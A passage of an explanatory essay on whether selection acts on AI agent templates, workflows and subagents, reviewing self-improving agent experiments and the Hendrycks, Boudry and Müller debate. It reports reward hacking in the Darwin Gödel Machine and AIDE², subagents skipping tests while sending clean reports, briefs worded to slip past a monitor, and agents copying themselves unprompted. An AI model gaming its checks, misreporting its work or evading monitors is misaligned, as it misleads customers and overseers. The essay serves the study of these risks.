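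The pooled figure correlated with the descendants' best scores at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, after Wang and colleagues removed results that would have counted towards both measures. Using it also produced slightly better agents. Starting from 40 per cent on the SWE-bench sample, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7 per cent and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3, a difference of two tasks in 60. The reduction in computing time was more convincing, at over half, though part of it came from running edits and tests in parallel.

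An orchestrator that reuses the brief of its top-rated subagent is relying on one good report, which is weak evidence of how the next ten agents will perform with the same brief.

### One parent at a time

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which keeps a single version of an agent's code as the incumbent instead of an archive of possible parents. A second agent rewrites this code, and the software grades the new version on AI research tasks, such as training a model to meet a target. The new version replaces the incumbent only if its grade is higher.

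In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The final agent was therefore the last of seven generations, and the other 92 rewrites left no offspring. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent the company's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. Every version had the same budget for each task, so the higher grades didn't come from a larger budget.

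The Darwin Gödel Machine made almost no progress when it kept only one parent, but that version accepted any child that could still edit code. AIDE² compares each child with its parent before accepting it. The contrast suggests that selection depends more on comparing children with their parents than on keeping a large store of ancestors, though the two systems used different models and tasks.

In AIDE², the second agent, the editor, writes every version, so the parent plays no part in making the child. Srikanth and colleagues tested whether an evolved agent would be a better editor. They did three runs with the incumbent from the first 50 steps as editor and three with the human-designed editor. The average final grade was 0.780 with the evolved editor and 0.782 with the human-designed one. The team calls the result inconclusive, so it neither supports nor refutes the earlier finding that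 improved agents make better offspring.

Selection also reduced reward hacking, although nobody had selected for that. Reward hacking means raising a measured score without achieving its purpose, and geneticists call such a side effect of selection a correlated response. The team had agents speed up small pieces of graphics-chip code and then checked how much of the gain survived inside a real training program. The first agent hacked the measure in about 21 of 38 cases (55 per cent) and the last in about 12 (32 per cent). The experiment doesn't show which rewrite caused the fall, but one candidate is a line in the final agent's prompts reminding the model that data it can't see will decide its score. The system also repaired a scoring script that crashed whenever a single test case failed, instead of exploiting the flaw.

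Selection by score produced a cheat in the Darwin Gödel Machine but less cheating in AIDE². A likely reason is that an edit in the Darwin Gödel Machine could disable the markers the check relied on, while AIDE² graded its agents on data they never saw.

### Evolving the instructions for a team

*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents the system closest to ordinary orchestration. The system evolves a workflow, a text that the orchestrator reads before starting a task. The workflow lists the subagents, their roles and instructions, what each must report, and the order in which the orchestrator should call them.

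A single model, Qwen3.6-27B, does the work, judges the results and writes the next workflow. For each task, it compares the newest result with the best so far, keeps the workflow that produced the better one, and revises that workflow using its own criticism. Over about ten rounds, the roles and instructions became more generic, while the rules on what to report and which agent to call next became more specific to the task.

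The system then transfers what it has found from text into the model's weights. The model runs the best workflow 18 times per task and ranks the runs. The team removes the workflow text from the records of up to 15 runs, trains the model on them, and uses another of the runs to check the training. Selection among runs is very mild at this step, since the ranking rejects only about two of the 18.

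After two such cycles, outside judges preferred the trained model's work to the original's in 69.9 per cent of comparisons on three new research tasks, up from 53.9 per cent after one cycle. On four public research benchmarks it scored 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per token of output. It did not improve outside research. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, its score fell from 37.3 to 35.2.

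Lee and colleagues also tested the effects of the text and the weights separately. When the original model followed workflows written by the trained model, its results beat those from its own workflows in 64 per cent of comparisons. When both models followed the trained model's workflows, the trained model beat the original in 71 per cent. The improvement was therefore inherited partly through the text and partly through the weights.

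A model that judges its own offspring could easily favour its own mistakes. Before training, the model's choices matched those of stronger outside models 73 per cent of the time, so more than a quarter of them were doubtful. After the second cycle, they matched 93 per cent of the time.

In this system, the workflow as a whole reproduces, rather than its individual subagents. A subagent's behavior affects the next workflow only through how the whole team's result is evaluated, so a free-riding subagent's instructions can survive along with the rest.

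### Programs that do their own copying

In all these systems, a designer wrote the copying step. In two other experiments, the agents copied themselves, although both experiments still rewarded good performance.

In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, Shvartzman and Ram (2024) evolved 1,000 small neural networks for 6,000 generations. Each network has a 100-bit genotype, which a separate decoder turns into the code that defines the network's layers. Every network learns two tasks from scratch, recognising handwritten digits and copying strings of bits. It then copies its own genotype, and its mistakes are the mutations. Accuracy on the digits determines how many offspring a network can expect, and offspring whose code won't run die at once.

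A network inherits its design but not its weights, whereas a subagent has standard weights and text that varies. The experiment reproduced effects known from bacteria, including competition between lineages that each carry a different useful mutation. Copying fidelity also evolved, because the genotype determines how much of a network's training goes into copying. The way an agent writes briefs could evolve similarly. An instruction such as "repeat these rules in full to every helper" raises the fidelity of everything written beside it, including bad habits.

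In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started with no copying. They filled 32 grids with 524,288 programs, each made of 32 random bytes of code for the Z80, an early microprocessor. In each round, or epoch, every program had a 1 in 64 chance of a random change to one byte. The software then joined pairs of programs end to end, ran the combined code and split the result back into two programs. A program copied itself only if the running code happened to write it over the other program in the pair.

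Programs that copied themselves emerged from the random bytes and took over the grids. Each grid also had a mathematical problem. Apart from a penalty for slow solutions, a program that solved it was certain to get a partner in that epoch, while the rest had a 30 per cent chance. But solving the problem didn't copy anything, so programs that copied themselves eventually overwrote those that could only calculate.

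The first successful copiers needed all 32 bytes for copying. As they spread, they displaced programs that solved problems, so the number of solved problems fell. It recovered when a copier appeared that used only a few bytes and left the rest free for calculation. In control runs, Cicala and colleagues removed the reward for solving problems, and the compact copier still took over, but more slowly. It had an advantage even without the reward because random changes were less likely to break it.

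Of the experiments here, these control runs come closest to selection without a judge, and they favoured reliable copying. The first copiers resemble subagents that keep delegating and deliver no finished work.

Language-model agents can also reproduce in simulated worlds. In Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s, simple creatures search a grid for sugar, and those that gather enough can have offspring. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) puts language-model agents in a similar world. Whether selection can occur in any such world depends on what a newborn agent receives. If it receives only standard weights and a standard prompt, it inherits nothing that distinguished its parent, as with a subagent started from an unchanged template. If it also receives its parent's instructions or notes, all three conditions can hold.

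### How ordinary orchestration compares

The table sets these systems beside an ordinary run in which subagents may delegate.

| System | What offspring inherit | What decides who has offspring | Length of the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Code | Own test score, less for parents with many children | 80 new agents |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Code | Pooled test results of the agent and its descendants | 800 test tasks |
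| AIDE² | Code | A higher grade than the incumbent's | 99 rewrites, 7 accepted |
| Evolved workflows | Workflow text, then weights | The model's own verdict | About 10 rounds per task in each of 2 cycles |
| Self-replicating networks | A 100-bit design | Accuracy, and code that runs | 6,000 generations |
| Z80 programs | Up to 32 bytes of code | Ability to overwrite others, helped by solving problems | 1 million epochs |
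| Ordinary run | Parts of a brief, settings, sometimes a context | Decisions to delegate | 3 layers by default in Claude Code |

In ordinary orchestration, as in the first four systems, a language model writes the variants as text or code, and the model's weights stay fixed while the agents work. Like those systems, ordinary orchestration can produce changes that no programmer wrote.

The research systems give competing agents the same tasks, but subagents in an ordinary run mostly get one job each, and the jobs differ, so the run doesn't test them fairly. If one brief leads to a sound repair 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, an orchestrator that tries each on one job and breaks ties at random will pick the better brief only 55 per cent of the time. After 60 jobs each, it would pick the better one about 87 per cent of the time. Selection for good work is therefore weak in an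 ordinary run. Selection for a trait that directly affects delegation doesn't need a test, so the lack of testing limits the spread of useful variants more than that of prolific ones.

Ordinary runs also lack the time for extensive testing. The main SWE-bench experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine took two weeks and cost about $22,000. An agent in its archive could become a parent at any later point in the experiment, while an ordinary subagent can leave offspring only during its run.

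Templates and saved workflows come much closer, depending on what the user does with old versions. A user who lets an agent rewrite a template and always continues with the newest one is using the same procedure as the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that barely improved. A user who keeps the old template whenever the new one does worse on the same jobs is using AIDE²'s procedure. A company that stores many templates, tests them and has agents develop the best ones further has built most of a Darwin Gödel Machine.

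These experiments followed whole agents, workflows or small programs under rules the experimenters had set. They show that selection can act on text and code written by language models. None of them measured selection among subagents doing ordinary work, so they provide no estimate of how often a habit such as test-skipping spreads by selection in everyday runs.

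## Is this natural selection, breeding or the growth of a single system?

Suppose a company tries several templates for its subagents and keeps the one whose repairs cost least, which happens to encourage test-skipping. Test-skippers then leave more descendants than careful agents, so the Price equation's covariance between test-skipping and number of descendants is positive. Some writers would call this natural selection, and others would call it breeding because somebody chose the template. The orchestrator and its subagents can also be seen as parts of a single system, in which case new subagents are growth rather than offspring. The arithmetic is the same under all three readings, but they lead to different predictions, above all about whether the agents that spread will tend to serve themselves at other people's expense.

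### Competition as the selector

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that Lewontin's conditions are all that Darwinian evolution needs and that AI agents will meet them. Hendrycks replaces inheritance with a looser condition, retention, which requires only that each version resemble the one before it, so nothing has to reproduce. Web browsers are one of the paper's examples. Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer in 2022 in favour of Edge, which shares its underlying technology with Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread even though browsers don't have offspring. By this standard, an orchestrator that models one brief on an earlier one has retention, even if no subagent can spawn another.

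The second step in the argument is that natural selection tends to favour selfishness, by which Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything that an agent told "don't break the law" can, and it has more options when breaking the law would help it. An agent told to run the tests is likewise at a disadvantage against one told to make sure that no report mentions a failing test.

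Hendrycks argues in an appendix that selection among AI agents can be natural even though people choose which agents to copy, because competition leaves them little choice. A manager may prefer careful agents, but if rivals use cheap agents to sell repairs at a third of the price, the manager will probably buy cheap agents too. On this view "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection", and it makes little difference that a human chooses the agents. Hendrycks adds that anyone who thinks selection will be negligible has to argue that adaptation will be slow, that there will be few different agents and that they will hardly compete.

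The argument applies to test-skipping, though, only if skipping tests gives agents a competitive advantage. If customers run the tests themselves and return the repairs that fail, the same competition favours careful agents. Hendrycks expects such checks to lapse. In one of the paper's fictional scenarios, human overseers find nothing to correct for months or years, and companies then remove them to save money.

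### Darwinian by degrees

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich grant that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that anything about selfishness follows. They accuse Hendrycks of using two definitions of selection. His argument begins with a minimal one, which covers any inherited difference in reproduction, but its alarming conclusion depends on a narrower one, in which nobody guides the selection. Dog breeding meets the minimal definition. Dogs vary in temper and inherit it, and breeders have killed or declined to breed dogs that attacked people. Many breeds became meek and obedient as a result.

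Boudry and Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book to judge how Darwinian a case is. The book places populations in an imaginary space with one dimension for each of several properties. Animals and plants evolving in the wild are the paradigm cases. Marginal cases lie further out and include computer viruses that copy themselves without varying, and empires that grow at different rates without a clear moment of birth.

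One of the dimensions is the smoothness of the fitness landscape. On a smooth landscape, a small change in an organism makes a small difference to its fitness, so improvements can build up step by step, whereas on a rugged one a small change may ruin its fitness. Another dimension is how far success depends on an individual's own features, such as a finch's deep beak, rather than its circumstances, such as the rich soil where a plant happened to grow. The table applies these and other dimensions to subagents that can delegate.

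| Dimension | Paradigm case | Subagents that can delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of copying | High, with occasional errors | High for a missing rule, often low for a habit |
| Fitness landscape | Smooth | Often rugged, since one word can reverse an instruction |
| Dependence on own features | Strong | Weak, apart from readiness to delegate |
| Reproductive specialisation | High, as with eggs and sperm | High, since software settings limit who can spawn |
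| Source of inheritance | One or two parents | Parents, and any notes that agents share |
| Direction by intelligence | None | Models write the briefs and often choose among them |

Ordinary orchestration is far from the paradigm on most rows. Boudry and Friederich consider the last dimension the most important, following Dennett, who used the scheme to describe how human culture has become more deliberate. They distinguish intelligence that directs variation, as when an engineer designs a change, from intelligence that directs selection, as when a breeder picks the parents. They think the second matters more, because an informed chooser changes the outcome even when the variation is random.

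They call guided selection domestication, and its defining feature is control over reproduction. According to *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”*, this criterion was already in use in the second half of the nineteenth century. House cats are only partly domesticated by that measure, because most choose their own mates. An animal that escapes human control and breeds on its own has gone feral. Domestication does not imply safety, since people have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

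If only the orchestrator can spawn subagents, and a person sets the quota, the team is fully domesticated. A subagent with the spawning tool is more like a house cat. The user decides how many layers are allowed and which templates include the tool, but the subagent decides whether to spawn others.

Boudry and Friederich also dispute that competition must erode safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish crashes. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aviation, since it has so many uses and its inner workings are obscure. Competition can also favour careful agents only to the extent that buyers can tell them from the others, and a subagent's failures can be much harder to notice than a plane crash. The buyer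 of a software repair, for example, may not find out for months that nobody ran the tests.

### Breeders and ecosystems

The dispute moved to PNAS in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, a warning by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry). They use "evolvable AI" to mean AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. A major transition is a change such as the origin of multicellular life, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts seven or eight so far in nearly four billion years.

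Müller and colleagues distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment without anyone imposing it. The simulation Tierra is an example of the second. Its small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Nobody set them a task, and parasites evolved among them.

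In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry finds this distinction very close to the one between domesticated and feral, but disagrees with Müller and colleagues about which side current AI is on. Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem, while Boudry sees it as breeding, because people chose the benchmarks that determined which agents had offspring.

They also disagree about how long a breeder can stay in control. Breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at escaping. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* reports that Müller and colleagues expect AI to be different, because developers select for cognitive ability, which is what gives breeders their control. Boudry points to chess programs, which have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess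 program can only move pieces on a board, so the experiments in the previous section are a closer comparison. Selection by score led to cheating in the Darwin Gödel Machine but reduced it in AIDE², so selecting for ability can have harmful or helpful side effects.

Müller and colleagues also warn that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose 100 briefs encourage test-skipping, and five of them use wording that a monitor misses. The monitor removes 90 per cent of the other 95, leaving 9.5 of those on average. The five now make up 34 per cent of the bad briefs, up from 5 per cent. If agents copy the surviving briefs until there are 100 again and the monitor makes a second pass, briefs with the missed wording will make up 84 per cent of what is left. If nobody copies the survivors, the monitor has just cut the number of bad briefs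 from 100 to about 15, as its owner intended.

Anyone can copy and alter a published template or an openly available model, so many users shape what spreads. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry answers that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of breeders, each with their own preferences and often without a plan. Having many breeders may even make it less likely that one type of AI will prevail everywhere. This seems right as long as their preferences differ. If every user of a shared collection of templates wants low bills and clean reports, their choices will favour the same traits, as a single breeder's would.

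Boudry then condensed these objections into a letter to PNAS. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even careful breeding can go wrong, because the evaluation of a complex AI system is bound to be "phenotypic". The breeder sees what the system does in tests but not the mechanism behind it, and may therefore miss rare catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments, sometimes without being told to.

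The point about rare failures is sound, because detecting them can take thousands of tests. If a template causes a serious failure once in 1,000 tasks, the probability of seeing no failure in n tests is 0.999^n, which is 94 per cent for 60 tests. A company that approves the template and runs it on 10,000 tasks should expect about ten failures. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure before approval, it would need about 3,000 tests.

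Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders have always worked this way, judging dogs by their looks and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That is true, but it doesn't show that the method is safe. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

Boudry's claim that a deployed model has nothing to gain from deceiving anyone, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception works, is more important for orchestrators. In biology, a moth's false eyespots count as deception because moths that fool birds leave more offspring. A language model that misleads a user isn't copied more as a result. Boudry is right about the weights during a run, but whether the claim holds for a brief depends on the design. If an orchestrator reuses the briefs that led to clean reports,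 and one brief gets clean reports by having subagents skip the tests, that brief is copied more because its reports are misleading. The loop that Boudry finds missing then exists, although it runs through a paragraph of text and doesn't require any agent to want anything.

Nobody in the exchange defends letting AI agents reproduce freely. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and he and Friederich agree that AI systems competing without supervision would be dangerous. Rana and Singh find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but too vague to enforce. They would replace it with fixed limits, such as forbidding agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own.

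### When the chooser is an AI

An orchestrator that rates ten reports and reuses the best brief fits neither the breeder scenarios, where a human is in charge, nor ecosystems, where nobody is. Boudry and Friederich come closest to this case when they discuss AI systems that plan their own evolution. Such systems would no longer be domesticated, since no human would control their reproduction, but Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect blind selection either, because the AI would choose with foresight.

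That answer assumes that the chooser has foresight about the trait. In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin distinguishes methodical selection, in which a breeder pursues a goal, from unconscious selection, in which people keep their favourite animals and change the breed without meaning to. An orchestrator could do both at once. If it methodically selects for quick repairs with clean reports, and skipping tests produces them, it also unconsciously selects for skipping tests. Whether selection is blind therefore has to be settled separately for each trait. An intelligent chooser can still fail to notice many of the traits it selects for, and an orchestrator may share its subagents' blind spots because they often run on the same weights.

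Lo and Zhao provide a way to calculate what happens when a capable chooser aims at the wrong thing. In their model, each agent takes one of two actions, and in each generation chance determines which action succeeds for everybody. To make this concrete, let the actions be running the full tests and skipping them, and suppose that in some rounds the tests are worth their cost and in others they waste the budget. Agents that took the right action leave m offspring each, and the rest leave none. If testing is right with probability p, and the agents of a lineage test with probability f, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

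log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest when f equals p. A lineage that always takes the action more likely to succeed dies out the first time the other action succeeds.

Now the environment changes, and p rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Nearly all agents still test with probability 0.4, so their lineage grows about 8 per cent less per generation than it could. One agent in 10,000 already tests with probability 0.6. Lo and Zhao compare three ways in which the population can catch up.

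Under Darwinian evolution, habits are fixed, so the rare lineage must outgrow the common one. Lamarckian evolution is named after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that animals pass on what they acquire in life. Under it, the common lineage also learns. In the simulations, each generation closes a tenth of the remaining gap and passes on the improvement. Agent-directed evolution adds a search before the learning. The agent generates variants of itself, each closing a random share of the gap, up to half, and an evaluator keeps the best. The table gives the average number of generations needed to recover most of the lost growth.

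| Mechanism | 90% recovered | 99% recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 125 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 11 | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant per generation | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants per generation | 2.0 | 3.9 |

Darwinian selection is slow mostly because the better lineage starts out rare and has to multiply for a long time before it affects the average. Learning and search avoid this wait. They also make selection less important, because the difference in fitness between two lineages shrinks as they become more alike. In the long run, learning and search produce nearly all the improvement. An orchestrator that drafts several briefs, rates the results and revises the best one is much closer to this third mechanism than to the evolution of Darwin's finches, and to that extent "natural selection" is a poor name for what it does.

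Learning beats selection in the long run only if it closes enough of the gap each generation, which in this example means more than 7.8 per cent. The model assumes that every variant moves in the right direction and that the evaluator can identify the one closest to the best behaviour.

If the evaluator has the wrong target, more search only leads to the wrong behaviour sooner. Selection on real outcomes can still correct this, because the rare lineage with the right behaviour eventually takes over. How long this takes depends on the size of the mistake, and we can estimate it with the formula for the growth rate.

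Selection quickly removes large errors in the evaluator's judgement, but slight ones can last for well over a thousand generations. Suppose the evaluator aims for agents to test with probability 0.55 when 0.6 would be best. The common lineage soon matches that target and grows only about 0.5 per cent less per generation than it could. A lineage that tests with probability 0.6 would then need about 1,800 generations to go from one agent in 10,000 to half of the population. If the evaluator aims for 0.2 instead, the common lineage loses about a third of its potential growth in each generation, and the better lineage reaches half of the population within about 30 generations.

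The correction has two requirements that orchestrators may not meet. First, some lineage must have kept the right behaviour. If all ten subagents skip the tests, there is no better lineage for selection to favour. Second, real outcomes must affect which subagents have offspring. If a fault is found weeks after the run, the subagents that left it in the program have already finished, and it can influence the next generation only if someone traces it to a brief or a template.

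If a person checks the actual repairs and discards the templates that led to bad ones, that person is the breeder, even though an AI makes the choices in between. Similarly, a landowner who inspects the herd is still its breeder after hiring someone to pair the animals. If nobody looks beyond the orchestrator's ratings, the orchestrator becomes the breeder, and the user influences the process only through the wording of the first instruction.

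### A team as one body

Finally, subagents may not form a Darwinian population at all. A human body contains trillions of cells that differ, divide and die, but people don't usually call its growth from a fertilised egg natural selection. Boudry and Friederich list such growth among the marginal cases because the cells' success does not depend on differences in fitness. If an orchestrator and its subagents are one individual, the subagents may be like cells that it makes when it needs them and sheds when their work is done.

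Boudry's own evidence suggests that this reading overstates how unified these systems are. *What Does AI Want?* quotes the engineer Eric Drexler on AI systems that start dozens of models for brief tasks, "coordinating with no persistent, unified entity". That description would fit many orchestrators. Most teams also break up at the end of a run, whereas a body's cells work for it throughout its life.

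A more exact test, from Rainey (2026) in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, is whether reproduction and heredity occur at the level of the whole. In honeybees they do. Colonies differ, they produce daughter colonies, and the daughters resemble the parent colony because they descend from its queen. Bees are in turn made of cells, so selection can act on colonies, bees and cells at the same time, and not always in the same direction.

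By this standard, an ordinary team is not a Darwinian individual, because the next run starts from stored files, not from the last team. Rainey describes today's large AI systems as "persistence without descent". They accumulate improvements through retraining, in a way that resembles Lamarckian evolution, but have no offspring. An orchestrator whose templates and notes improve from run to run fits the same description.

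Whether competition among subagents resembles cancer depends on whether teams reproduce. In a tumour, selection among cells opposes selection among bodies. If teams have no offspring, there is no selection among teams for selection among subagents to oppose. A subagent that fills every free place with helpers still behaves like a tumour cell, but it harms the user's purpose rather than the team's reproduction.

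Bodies restrain their cells because, over hundreds of millions of years, bodies that failed to do so left fewer offspring. But a developer sets a depth limit, so when a variant gets around it, selection won't improve the limit and a person will have to.

Selection at two levels becomes possible once a company copies whole teams. Suppose two of the ten agents in team A and eight of the ten in team B skip tests, so half of all agents do. In both teams, each test-skipper leaves three offspring and each careful agent leaves two, and copying is perfect. The share of test-skippers rises from 20 to 27 per cent in A and from 80 to 86 per cent in B. The company then sets up four new teams of equal size, each with the same mix of agents as the team it was copied from.

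| New teams | Test-skippers across the company |
|---|---|
| Two copies of A, two of B | 56% |
| Three copies of A, one of B | 42% |
| One copy of A, three of B | 71% |

If the company copies A more often, perhaps because its repairs hold up, test-skipping declines overall even though it spread within both teams. Selection within teams then conflicts with selection between teams, as selection among cells conflicts with selection among bodies in cancer. Here selection between teams is stronger, as it was when Rainey's colleagues kept only the mixed communities of red and green bacteria. But if the company judges teams by speed and clean reports and prefers B, there is no conflict, because selection at both levels favours test-skippers. Only the customers are harmed. The test-skippers are then like muscle cells rather than cancer cells, since they help their team reproduce under the company's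 rule.

Some cancers outlive the body they came from. Rainey cites transmissible tumours in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish. Each began as cells of one animal and became a separate lineage that has kept evolving as it spreads. A subagent that ends with its run leaves no such lineage. The closest counterpart is a note that advises against running the tests and that agents copy from one team's memory into another's. The note can persist after every agent in the original team has stopped.

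Groups can also start to reproduce without anyone deciding to copy them. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey describes bacteria in a pond with reeds. The bacteria need oxygen from the surface, so they form a mat around each reed. When a mat grows too heavy it collapses, and cells from another mat colonise the empty reed. The new mat resembles the one its founders came from. Mats thus have parents and offspring because the reeds are spaced apart, even though the cells have no ability of their own to make a mat reproduce. Something similar could happen in a company with a fixed number of projects, if staff who start a new one habitually copy the folder of a project that is still running.

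Inheritance between groups may be poor at first and improve later. Rainey imagines communities of red and green cells in which only one in ten daughter communities resembles its parent. A mutation then makes the red cells interact with the green ones, and half of the daughters resemble their parent. A community with this mutation would soon leave more descendants of the favoured type than any other. The equivalent among agent teams would be a workflow that records all its own arrangements, so that anyone who copies the folder gets a team that behaves like the original.

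Rainey expects that this might happen on a large scale among businesses. Businesses differ and compete, but they don't ordinarily have offspring, because much of what makes a firm work is knowledge held by its staff. Rainey speculates that if a firm's routines and accumulated knowledge were stored in AI systems that someone could copy to a new site, the new business would resemble the old one in heritable ways, and competition could select among lineages of businesses. Agent teams are already easy to copy, since their templates, workflows and notes are files. Whether teams have descendants depends on whether people regularly found new ones from copies of those that did well, and on what they count as doing well.
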